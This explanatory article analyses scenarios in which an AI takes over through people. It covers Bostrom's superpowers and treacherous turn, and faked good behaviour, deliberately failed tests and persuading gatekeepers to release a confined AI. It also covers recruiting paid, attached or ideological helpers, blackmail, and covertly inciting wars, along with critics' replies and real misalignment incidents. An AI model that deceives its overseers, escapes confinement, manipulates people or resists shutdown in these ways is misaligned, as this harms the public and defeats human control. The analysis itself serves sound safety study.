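# How a superintelligent AI might take over through people: winning human supporters and provoking wars

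## What would it mean for an AI to take over through people?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the most damaging people in history gained control of large parts of the world by using words to convince others, not by being physically the strongest. He therefore considers the usual film version of a takeover, in which robots do the work, a misconception. The encyclopedia article *AI takeover*, which reports Ord's view, says a superintelligent AI might use this talent to recruit human support or to covertly incite a war between humans. In the first case, people knowingly support the AI and do what it cannot do for itself. In the second, human groups fight a war that the AI secretly started (called a "catalytic" war in strategic studies), and the AI gains from the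 damage to both sides.

### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains include mathematics and engineering, but also politics, bargaining and reading other people. Arguments that a superintelligence would be persuasive therefore rest partly on the definition, since a system that was hopeless with people would not qualify, even if it excelled at physics. Whether anyone will build a system that meets the whole definition is a separate question.

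A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but no better at getting them right. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither case involves malice. The first is more worrying for takeover through people because the training made the systems better at convincing them.

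Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control", which is broader than takeover, for any scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that experts disagree sharply about it. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

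The usual explanation for why an AI would seek control, which Bostrom has argued at length, is that control is useful for almost any large goal, so the AI need not want power for its own sake. His example is a machine whose sole aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more with the whole world's resources than with one factory's, and it would do better if nobody could switch it off, since it can't make paperclips while it is off. Much the same reasoning applies to curing a disease or proving theorems, provided the goal is open-ended and nothing else in the system's aims holds it back. The argument depends heavily on those conditions. The psychologist Steven Pinker expects a culture of safety among engineers to prevent accidents of this kind, and the essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* questions a later step, the assumption that an AI with power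 would use it against human welfare. The argument explains why very different systems might all seek control, but not how likely any of them is to do so.

### Ways of getting people to act

An AI that works through people must influence what they do, and its methods matter. In the chapter on influence in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, El-Sayed, Brown, Keeling and colleagues (2024) sort these methods by how they affect a person's own judgment.

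Rational persuasion appeals to that judgment by offering reasons. For example, an AI assistant might persuade someone to exercise by explaining what exercise does for the heart, which they can check. Manipulation usually bypasses that judgment. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant whose training rewards engagement. It keeps a user working out with pop-ups that play on worries about body image and leave out the risks of overdoing it.

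Deception aims to produce a false belief. Bengio and colleagues mention a game-playing AI that had failed to answer another player and explained its silence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. El-Sayed and colleagues set aside the question of whether a machine can intend to deceive in the full human sense. *Artificial Influence* (2023) likewise sets intent aside when it defines persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. This seems the right policy for judging a takeover argument, because a false belief has the same consequences whether or not the system intended it.

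An AI with money could pay people to act without changing their beliefs. It could, for example, hire a courier who has no opinion about AI. The introductory essay *AI can win a conflict against us* treats paying people as perhaps the most straightforward method, and cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions in a way that didn't require being human. Payment can also exploit people, even when the deal leaves them better off. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a traveler with plenty of water who meets someone dying of thirst in the desert and charges them a high price for a drink.

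Coercion, such as blackmail, leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. A user reported that an early version of one leading chatbot said, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended the chatbot to produce threats, and Bengio and colleagues cite the incident as a small instance of misalignment. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet physically coerce people but could threaten and blackmail them, which requires only text and images.

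These categories overlap. Some philosophers count deception as a kind of manipulation, and others count manipulation as a kind of deception. A large enough payment to a desperate enough person can look like coercion. The hardest distinction to draw is between manipulation and legitimate persuasion. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. They also report that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence.

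Part of the disagreement about manipulation is over secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes exploited vulnerabilities and describes manipulation as often covert. El-Sayed and colleagues also treat covertness as a common feature, but they don't require it because there are plausible counterexamples. A person can recognize that a charity is using a photograph of a crying child to manipulate them and still donate.

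Other researchers hardly distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as "successful persuasion and manipulation", and gives success rates between about 82% and 99% for models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in an experiment on reversing attitudes. This definition includes subjects who were convinced by a good argument as well as those who were tricked, and it covers the opinions of AI models as well as those of people, so the success rates don't measure how often AI manipulates humans.

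The dispute matters in practice because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, rules strict enough to stop manipulation will probably also limit useful teaching and emotional support. It also affects what counts as a takeover, since a takeover happens against human wishes. If an AI persuaded people to hand over control by giving honest reasons that they could inspect and went on endorsing, it would be odd to say that it had acted against their wishes, but consent obtained by manipulation would count for very little. Someone who cannot tell honest persuasion from manipulation will therefore not always be able to tell whether people delegated control or an AI took it.

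### Supporters, unwitting helpers and people who use AI as a tool

A supporter knowingly backs an AI's interests or plans. For example, Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that, as people become more attached to AI systems, some will try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. An unwitting helper, like the courier above, contributes to an AI's plan without knowing whom or what their work serves.

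Unwitting help can be large in scale. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an AI that operates behind a network of ordinary-looking companies and employs human staff to avoid suspicion. Workers in a big firm, the paper notes, each see only part of the work and do not need to know who controls the whole. They would work for a salary, so the AI would not need to win them over. Unwitting helpers can't reveal a plan they don't know about, but they will probably stop if they discover the truth, and they will balk at anything that looks criminal. Knowing supporters will take risks and use initiative on the AI's behalf, though they can also have second thoughts or talk to a journalist.

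Whether an AI has taken over also depends on whose aims it serves. If a dictator uses a chatbot to write propaganda, the dictator is still in charge and the chatbot is a tool, so this is not an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues accordingly separate malicious use by people from malfunctions, which include loss of control. They also allow that someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it, so the two categories can overlap. A person using an AI and an AI pursuing its own aims can look identical from the outside. Someone who follows an assistant's advice is in effect following whoever controls the assistant, and may have no way to find out who or what that is.

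Human operators ran most of the documented attempts to influence people with AI. These cases can show whether the methods work, but not that an AI would adopt them for its own purposes.

### Where the idea of an incited war comes from

*AI takeover* cites different sources for the idea that an AI might recruit human supporters and the idea that it might covertly incite a war. For recruiting supporters, it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which includes skill at manipulating people in a longer list of what Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, following Bostrom, calls "cognitive superpowers". For inciting a war, it cites Chris Baraniuk's news report "Checklist of worst-case scenarios could help prepare for evil AI", published in *New Scientist* on May 23, 2016. The checklist was Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper *Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*.

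Federico Pistono was an independent researcher and Roman Yampolskiy a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They borrowed their approach from computer security, where researchers publish attacks so that others can build defenses. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, published in The Conversation, Yampolskiy compared the work to studying how diseases arise and spread in order to fight them. He and Pistono wrote about an AI that somebody makes malevolent on purpose. They listed who might want one, including armies, governments, corporations, doomsday cults and criminals, and left out accidental misalignment because others had already covered it.

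Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss war in two places, first in a passage on government. People have brought about coups with false information and assassinations, and the paper claims that a malevolent AI could easily do the same. A sufficiently advanced AI with access to the world's communications could stage several coups at once and "incite governments and populations against one another". They think its safest course would probably be to "twist the knobs just enough to create global chaos", then let humanity destroy or weaken itself while nobody suspected the AI. Governments that believed they were fighting terrorists would keep distrusting one another and launch cyber, economic and even physical attacks on one another. Private messages and social media data would help the AI plan each new round.

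That is the whole argument for incitement, and it is a sketch. Pistono and Yampolskiy do not name any war that an outsider started this way, or explain why two governments at odds would fight when they could settle. The only works they cite in the passage are about surveillance by intelligence agencies and the weakening of computer security. They may have left some of this out deliberately, since they say they omitted details that would be useful to malefactors and hard to fix quickly, but readers still have no evidence to check.

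The second place is a passage on military force. Pistono and Yampolskiy think a malevolent AI is very unlikely to use weapons against humans unless all its other options fail, because armed force is hard to hide and gives people time to organize. Yet they also say that, should the need arise, "striking a global conflict will be a very easy task". They support this by describing the world's nuclear arsenals, an estimated 10,144 weapons, many of them in aging and underfunded facilities whose security both trained officers and civilians had managed to breach. This evidence bears on whether an intruder could get near a weapon, which is much easier than causing a war between two states. It doesn't address whether an AI could persuade or trick governments into fighting, though popular summaries cite the quoted sentence, the paper's most confident one about war, for that claim.

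Pistono and Yampolskiy close with a list of what a malevolent superintelligence might attempt, from monopolizing resources to exterminating humanity. Provoking a war is not on the list, so they don't seem to have considered it their main finding. They also think such an AI would very likely try to enter politics or the courts itself, to avoid relying on human assistants.

The idea changed as others repeated it. Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do*, which credits *New Scientist*, puts "war" first in its subheading, but the article itself mentions a "propaganda coup" and existing nuclear stockpiles, and never mentions setting one nation against another. The encyclopedia's version keeps the incitement and the secrecy but narrows general chaos to a war. It also attributes the ability to superintelligence in general, whereas Pistono and Yampolskiy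 wrote about a machine that someone built to do harm.

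## What did Bostrom argue about persuasion and manipulation?

Persuasion plays a secondary role in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The takeover that the book describes in most detail ends with weapons far beyond present technology. The AI needs people mostly before that, while it is still software on somebody else's computer, to let it out or carry out tasks for it. Most of the argument is in chapter 6, where Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent AI wants control of the world and considers whether it could get it. Shorter passages in chapters 5, 8 and 9 deal with propaganda, faked good behavior and the people who guard an AI.

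Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but the argument about people runs roughly like this:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because they are somewhat more intelligent than other animals.
2. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human, in social matters as well as in science.
3. A large enough lead in social skill would let it get people to do what it needs.
4. It would need very little from them, because it could do the rest itself.

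Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence could probably take control even if it began as mere software, as long as it had no rivals of similar intelligence and nobody had put effective safeguards in place. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the book's central argument, reduces chapter 6 to the premise that even an early superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to take over all the planet's resources, including people. Software has no physical means of its own, and human helpers are one way it could get them.

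### Would a superintelligence be good with people?

Bostrom opens chapter 6 by claiming that human brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than other animals' brains. These faculties let people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge builds up from one generation to the next. A much more intelligent entity could build up knowledge faster, invent things sooner and plan better.

Superintelligence includes social skill by definition. Bostrom thinks the idea of a machine that is brilliant at physics but socially inept comes from existing computers, which calculate well but miss social cues, and from the reputation of the people who work with them. He grants that it might fit a "seed AI", his term for an early system that can improve itself. But a seed AI that was good enough at programming could give itself the abilities it lacked, including empathy and political judgment.

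That step assumes that a system can acquire social skill largely by thinking and programming. But learning to handle people presumably takes data about them, and perhaps practice on them. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that a superintelligence's advantage in technology would depend on its access to laboratories where design and modeling cannot replace physical experiments. The same limit may well apply to psychology, since a theory about how to win over a particular minister also needs testing. However, today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing from the start, so the socially inept early stage now looks like the less likely part of his scenario.

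Bostrom suggests that the gap between a superintelligent AI and humans might be more like the gap between an average human and a beetle or a worm than the gap between a genius and an average human. He doesn't think anyone can usefully put a number on it. Even if we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. So he instead lists tasks that would matter to an AI seeking power.

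### Six superpowers

An AI that is good enough at one of these tasks has what Bostrom calls a superpower. The table lists all six and the part people could play in each.

| Superpower | What it would let an AI do | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent | Could supply social skills that the AI lacks |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition | Could lead researchers to work on improving the AI |
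| Social manipulation | Model people's minds and influence them | Recruits human support, persuades gatekeepers to release a confined AI, and persuades states and organizations to adopt a course of action |
| Hacking | Break into computer systems | Can replace persuasion, for example in an escape |
| Technology research | Create weapons and surveillance systems | Could later make human help unnecessary |
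| Economic productivity | Generate wealth | Pays for influence and services |

Bostrom lists the three uses of social manipulation together without ranking them, but they differ a lot in difficulty. A gatekeeper is one person, whom the AI may have talked to for months. A state contains rival parties, courts, an army and a civil service, so persuading its president may not be enough to change what it does.

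Bostrom defines a superpower relative to the abilities of others. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, an AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. For social manipulation, strategizing and hacking, he says more loosely that the AI's skill must be high compared with that of other agents, such as rivals or the people it is trying to influence. He adds that at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An AI that was more persuasive than any living politician would therefore not have the social manipulation superpower if another AI were just as good. An AI could also lose the superpower without getting any worse, if everyone else improved.

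Persuasion also fits this definition less well than hacking or research does, because an AI could be better at persuasion than everyone else and still fail to get a particular person to agree to something. Bostrom partly allows for this by including the targets of influence in the comparison, but a stubborn person with no skill in argument can still refuse to listen.

An AI would not need all six superpowers at first, because it could use some to get the others. Intelligence amplification would obviously be enough, and Bostrom adds that strategizing and social manipulation together would be too. For example, an AI that couldn't improve its own code might persuade talented researchers to devote their careers and their employers' computers to improving it. The researchers might think this was their own idea, and much of their work would look like ordinary AI research.

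### Where the takeover scenario needs people

Bostrom divides his illustrative takeover into four phases.

In the first phase, which he calls pre-criticality, scientists build the seed AI and programmers do most of the work of improving it. The AI depends completely on people, but it has no need to manipulate them because they are already doing their jobs.

The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI. Each improvement then makes it better at finding the next, and its abilities rise very quickly. Bostrom gives people no particular role in this phase.

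People matter most in the third phase of Bostrom's scenario, covert preparation. The AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade its gatekeepers to connect it to the internet. Bostrom suggests that it could then persuade human collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands" in the physical world. But he also describes ways to do both without persuasion. The AI could hack its way out of confinement, and it could take over robots and automated laboratories or buy the services it wants. An AI that couldn't persuade people would therefore have fewer options but could still succeed, provided that its other superpowers are as strong as he supposes.

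The last phase, overt implementation, starts when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding and no longer needs to persuade anyone. It might kill everyone with a weapon it developed in secret, or humanity might die out as a side effect of enormous construction projects.

Bostrom says an AI might gain power without inventing new weapons, by hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets or biasing the flow of information. But he adds that such routes may be "unnecessarily slow" compared with machines that work at the scale of molecules, because human minds and bodies are slow. He regarded political influence as possible but probably second best, although people often cite his book for the idea that an AI would recruit human support. If such machines turn out to be impossible, or to take decades of laboratory work, politics would look much more attractive to an AI.

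The AI in the scenario also never sets human groups against each other or provokes a war. The closest it comes is a mention of hacking into human weapon systems, which would give the AI weapons of its own. A note to chapter 8 raises the risk of war between countries racing to develop superintelligence, but the cause there is the countries' rivalry rather than an AI's plan. *Superintelligence* therefore supports the recruitment route much better than the war route.

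Bostrom stipulates that the AI will not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can foresee its failure, and he warns against fixating on details that nobody can know. Both points are fair, but they make his scenario hard to test by looking for flaws. A critic who finds a flaw in one plan has shown only that the AI would choose another, so the argument has to rest on its general premises.

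### One pliable accomplice

Bostrom uses a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, to illustrate an AI's need for human hands. The AI designs biological molecules and has commercial laboratories make them. One person then receives the parcels and combines the contents, which form a primitive machine that the AI can use to build better ones. The AI might have paid, blackmailed or fooled this person. Bostrom points out that only the scientific part of the plan needs superhuman ability, since human swindlers find gullible strangers online and get them to follow simple instructions every day.

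He draws a general lesson: "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." The AI needs some way to act on the world, but one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the covert phase. Later in the chapter he says that an ordinary screen would be enough if it let the AI get information to an accomplice. The accomplice need not be a supporter and could be an unwitting helper who thinks they have found easy part-time work.

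One strength of the argument is that it holds even if most people are sensible and suspicious, because the AI can keep asking. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 in 100 people would agree to a request, and that each decides independently. If the AI asks 300 people, the chance that at least one agrees is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if 1 in 100 would report the request to somebody who took it seriously, the chance of at least one report is also about 95%. The AI's prospects then depend on whether it can pick people who are likely to agree and make the request seem too ordinary to report.

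The weak point is the technology, because one accomplice is enough only if the first crude machine leads to better ones with little further human help. Otherwise, the AI would need many people to run power stations, mines and factories for years. Later writers who leave out this technology therefore give the AI many more human allies.

A large following would also weaken an advantage that Bostrom describes in chapter 5. Members of a human conspiracy have to worry about one another. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and shut out the rest, 35 of the 60 may then do the same to the other 25, and everyone involved can foresee this. An AI that is a single unified agent avoids this problem, but some of it would return if the AI had thousands of human supporters, who could quarrel, defect or try to seize the project for themselves.

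### Persuading whole populations

The book's most ambitious claim about persuasion is also in chapter 5, where Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive technological lead would use it to create a "singleton", a political order with no outside opponents. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world. One reason, he suggests, is that the attempt would have caused appalling losses. Greater technological superiority would reduce those losses. He first imagines a nation that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. Then he imagines one so far ahead that its propaganda about the virtues of global unity could persuade a great majority of people in other nations, which would then disarm voluntarily.

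The persuader in this passage is a nation, so the case is closer to people using AI as a tool than to an AI takeover. Bostrom is not sure there would be any cogent moral objection if the nation meant to benefit everybody, for instance by setting up a fair world government. That seems too quick, because he calls the campaign "advertising and propaganda" and doesn't say whether it would give people honest reasons, which matters however well the new order treated them.

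Bostrom offers no evidence that such a campaign could succeed, and two cases in his book suggest how hard it might be. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share American missile-defense technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev didn't believe him, objecting that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom concludes that mistrust ruled out the proposal whether or not Reagan was sincere. In the other case, Britain used decoded German messages to warn Stalin that Germany was preparing to invade. Stalin refused to believe the warning, partly because the British would not say how they knew.

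Both messages were apparently in the listener's interest, but they failed because of who sent them. Greater eloquence would probably not have helped much. An AI might get around this by hiding its identity or speaking through people the listener already trusts, but its success would then depend on the disguise as well as its skill at persuasion. Bostrom allows for something like this in a note, where he imagines a superintelligence that controls world events so subtly that no human notices.

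### Faked cooperation and human gatekeepers

An AI can also influence people by how it behaves. In chapter 8, Bostrom criticizes the idea that developers could test a superintelligence in a closed environment and release it if it behaved well. An intelligent AI with harmful aims would behave as well in the test as one with harmless aims, because good behavior would get it released. Its behavior would change later, when it was strong enough not to care what people think. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". Before then, the AI might also fail tests on purpose to avoid alarming people with its progress.

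This deception is aimed at a small group, the engineers, and could work without any persuasive speeches. Bostrom tells a story about how circumstances might make it easier. Early driverless trucks crash and a military drone kills civilians. Engineers fix the problems by making the systems smarter, and accidents become less frequent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true of every system they have seen. By the time a much more capable AI passes its tests, whole industries and many distinguished careers depend on going ahead. The AI has hardly had to manipulate anybody, because people have applied a reasonable lesson from experience to a case where it fails.

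Bostrom also considers an AI that doesn't mind being switched off. It might malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something valuable. They would then trust the next system more, and that system might have much the same goals.

In chapter 9, Bostrom considers how developers might confine an AI. They can keep it away from robots and networks, but somebody has to communicate with it for it to be useful. "Human beings are not secure systems," he writes, especially against a superintelligent persuader. Developers could restrict the AI to text, or to yes-or-no answers. He doubts that banning sound and pictures would help much, because books have changed many people's minds without being able to reply to their readers. Complete isolation would make the system useless, and he thinks the isolation would end as soon as anybody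 looked at the results, because the AI could have shaped them with an observer in mind.

Bostrom cites informal experiments in which Yudkowsky role-played a confined AI and sometimes persuaded a gatekeeper to release it. They are weak evidence of how trained staff guarding an actual system would respond, because there were only a few experiments, the conversations remain private, and nothing real was at stake.

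Chapter 9 also describes much more ordinary human weaknesses, such as impatience. A tripwire is a mechanism that shuts an AI down when it detects signs of dangerous activity. Bostrom notes that it adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on with no changes or only a token one. An AI could benefit from that impatience without having caused it.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

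Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed the argument's first premise, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), praises the book's opening chapters but points out that brains grew a great deal over the course of evolution before humans appeared, and no species gained anything like human power from it. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a much simpler animal. Davis asks whether the two might instead be like an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has by far the larger brain but mice do well outside its control.

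The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in February 2015. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that an AI would not need to be all-powerful, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power. It also calls the gap between an elephant and a mouse a poor guide, because machines could have advantages that no animal brain has, mainly speed. At a million times human speed, an AI could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Davis had already objected that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same work if you are willing to wait, but MIRI answers that people should worry about time savings on that scale.

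MIRI has the stronger argument in this exchange about scientific theory, but speed seems to help much less with persuasion. An AI could spend the equivalent of months preparing each reply and talk to many people at once. But people would still need the usual time to listen, make up their minds and sleep, and a parliament would still take weeks to pass a law. MIRI concedes that if a discovery in physics requires a huge particle accelerator, building it may delay the AI more than thinking does. People are likely to delay it in a similar way, which is also why Bostrom expected political routes to be slow.

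Other critics accept that humans are powerful but doubt that individual intelligence is the reason. In *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant noted that Bostrom's own explanation relies on culture. Perhaps power comes more from better ways to store and share information than from general intelligence. Another participant claimed that humans of 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern people with technology. Somebody replied that Stone Age humans had nevertheless spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both observations seem right, and together they suggest that intelligence was necessary for human power but far from sufficient. If so, human help would be more useful to an AI than Bostrom supposed, because organizations run by people hold so much of the world's accumulated power.

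Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. MIRI remarks that the link between intelligence and power is trivial if "intelligence" is just a name for a certain kind of power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being told that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. He adds that Stalin would, by that standard, be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was cunning, but he also had a party, a secret police and an office from which to direct them. An AI that was superintelligent in the ordinary sense, and excelled at reasoning and invention, would have none of these at the start. The dispute is over whether it could get them by reasoning well, which a definition of intelligence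 can't settle.

According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor's views, even capable AI systems depend on human and institutional choices before they can wield power. Bostrom could agree and reply that a skilled manipulator would try to influence those choices. Kapoor's point still has some force, because the AI would have to succeed with many decision-makers who have different interests and can later reverse their decisions. A participant in *Superintelligence 8* made a similar point about an AI that did nothing but trade shares brilliantly, arguing that people would shut the stock markets before they let it own everything.

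Davis also argues that a master manipulator needs a good understanding of what people consider moral, because people will resist an AI that seems completely amoral. If an AI can understand human morality, he sees no great technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. MIRI replies that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. Many con artists understand decency well enough to imitate it for years. Davis's first point supports Bostrom's case, because if skill with people requires moral understanding, a superintelligence would presumably acquire it and be harder to recognize as dangerous.

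Davis proposes telling the AI to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He specifies dead people because Bostrom would otherwise predict that the AI will manipulate their preferences. This protects the standard from manipulation, but not the living people who would have to judge whether the AI was keeping to it. Davis also suggests an "off" switch that the machine cannot block, but the AI would have no need to block it if it could talk the person in charge out of using it.

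The policy researcher Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, was more sympathetic. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) finds that the book shows that nobody should ignore the risk. But he says it "hardly settles the issue" of whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else and take over, and he collects the doubts of three other researchers. The economist Robin Hanson argues that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outpace the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress faster, which weakens the case for a sudden acceleration. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, suggested that growing complexity might limit AI as it limits human minds, but added that nobody knew enough to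 do more than guess.

None of the three was writing about persuasion, but their doubts are directly relevant to the social manipulation superpower, which only one agent can have at a time. Bostrom himself says the speed of the takeoff matters for this reason. If many projects improve at a similar pace, no AI will have the superpower, and a manipulative AI will have to compete for people's trust with other AI systems, some of which will work for the people it is trying to win over.

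## Why would an AI want human supporters, and how could it win them?

An AI without the advanced machines of Bostrom's scenario would need people for much more than mixing the contents of a few parcels.

### What people can supply

The most obvious thing software lacks is a body. Somebody has to replace failed parts in a data center, drive trucks and run experiments. AISafety.info suggests that an AI could get access to a laboratory through people it had hired or otherwise persuaded. Robots could do some of this work, so an AI will probably need people for it less as robots improve.

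Legislators decide an AI's legal standing. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and that legislators in other states have introduced more detailed bills. One, before the Missouri House of Representatives, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as company directors or managers. Laws like these would give an AI more reason to find human allies, because a person could buy a building or found a company on its behalf without the AI appearing in the paperwork.

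Money is less of a problem, since an AI might earn plenty by trading or selling software. But unless it keeps all its money in cryptocurrency, it needs a person to hold a bank account for it.

Other powers come with a job. A system administrator has passwords, a minister can approve contracts, and a general can order troops to move. An AI might steal the passwords, but the general's authority would be harder to steal, since soldiers obey partly because they believe the general has a right to command them. Even a successful coup can fail later without this legitimacy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers needed other people's cooperation to keep the country working. Davidson thinks that sufficiently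 powerful AI might remove this check by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a small team that studied how an AI might cause human extinction. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team concluded an AI would fail unless it could persuade humans to help, hide its actions until it succeeded, set itself the goal of extinction, control the relevant physical systems and keep going without people afterwards. A takeover is easier than extinction in one respect, because the AI could leave people alive to run the power stations. But it would then need their cooperation, or at least their obedience, for much longer.

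### Why people might agree to help

An AI could use pay to recruit people who have no interest in AI. Most employees don't ask what their employer ultimately wants, and an AI that paid well wouldn't need to be especially charming. But someone who helps an AI for money may also inform on it for money or for immunity from prosecution. People also demand much more money once a job looks criminal. An AI could therefore buy a lot of ordinary work fairly easily, but it might not be able to hire anyone for the few tasks that mattered most to a takeover.

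A person who helps an AI out of affection is harder to buy off than one who helps for money. An AI companion that has talked to someone every day for years knows a lot about them and can listen for as long as they want to talk. Some users already form strong attachments to much simpler systems. A person this attached might do what the AI asks without understanding or sharing its aims. But people usually become attached to a particular character, which a company can alter or withdraw. Thousands of people who each love their own companion also don't have a common cause, and most people would refuse to commit a serious crime even for someone they love.

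Ideological supporters share a cause. Some people may come to think that machines would govern better than politicians, or that more intelligent beings should take over from humans. Believers work without pay, accept risks and recruit their friends, so one convert may bring in several more. But they will also judge the AI by the ideology, argue about what it requires, and perhaps leave if they learn that the AI's actual goal is something like making paperclips. An AI could avoid some of these problems by supporting an existing cause, such as a separatist movement, and never mentioning its own goal.

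Other people might help because they believe that AI systems deserve rights. Their support could be very useful to a misaligned AI, since they would act openly, legally and for decent reasons. If they won, the AI could own property in its own name. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to today's leading AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. They think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if one were, it would not have the kind of consciousness that personhood requires.

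The main safety worry about AI rights is that if an AI has a right to go on existing, people might not be allowed to turn it off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute versions of this worry to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, but argue that it is mistaken about US law. In their view, the law could recognize some future AI systems as natural persons and still require an off-switch, provided that the switch suspended the system reversibly and preserved its weights (the learned numbers that make it what it is) and its current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, a person can consistently campaign for AI rights and want dangerous systems switched off. A misaligned AI would get much less help from such a person than from someone who thought any shutdown was murder.

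An AI could recruit people with grievances even if they don't like it. Someone who hates the government or a former employer may accept help against them from almost anybody. But such an alliance may end when the common enemy is beaten. Many people are also likely to resent AI itself, especially those who have lost their jobs to it.

Threats can work on people whom money and argument don't sway. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggests on his blog Cold Takes that AIs might use threats to gain the cooperation of political leaders or the chief executives of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. Unlike payment or friendship, however, a threat reveals to at least one person that the AI is hostile, which gives that person a strong reason to look for protection. For the threat to work, the victim must also believe that the AI can carry it out and will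 leave them alone if they obey.

Karnofsky also says that AIs might sincerely tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin (*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris 2023), he says that letting humans have a nice life on Earth could take a very small share of an AI civilization's resources. The promise might therefore be easy to keep. But a false promise would be just as easy to make, and nobody could enforce it once the AIs were in charge, so a careful supporter would ask for the reward in advance.

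### Could ordinary AIs win by numbers?

Karnofsky thinks the argument for worrying about an AI takeover doesn't need superintelligence, because AIs can be copied. He told Wiblin he would happily assume no AI will ever be more capable than the most capable humans.

Cold Takes gives an example based on a report by AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do whatever a person working from a computer can do. Training the AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on each machine. Karnofsky compares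 them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilization over the internet.

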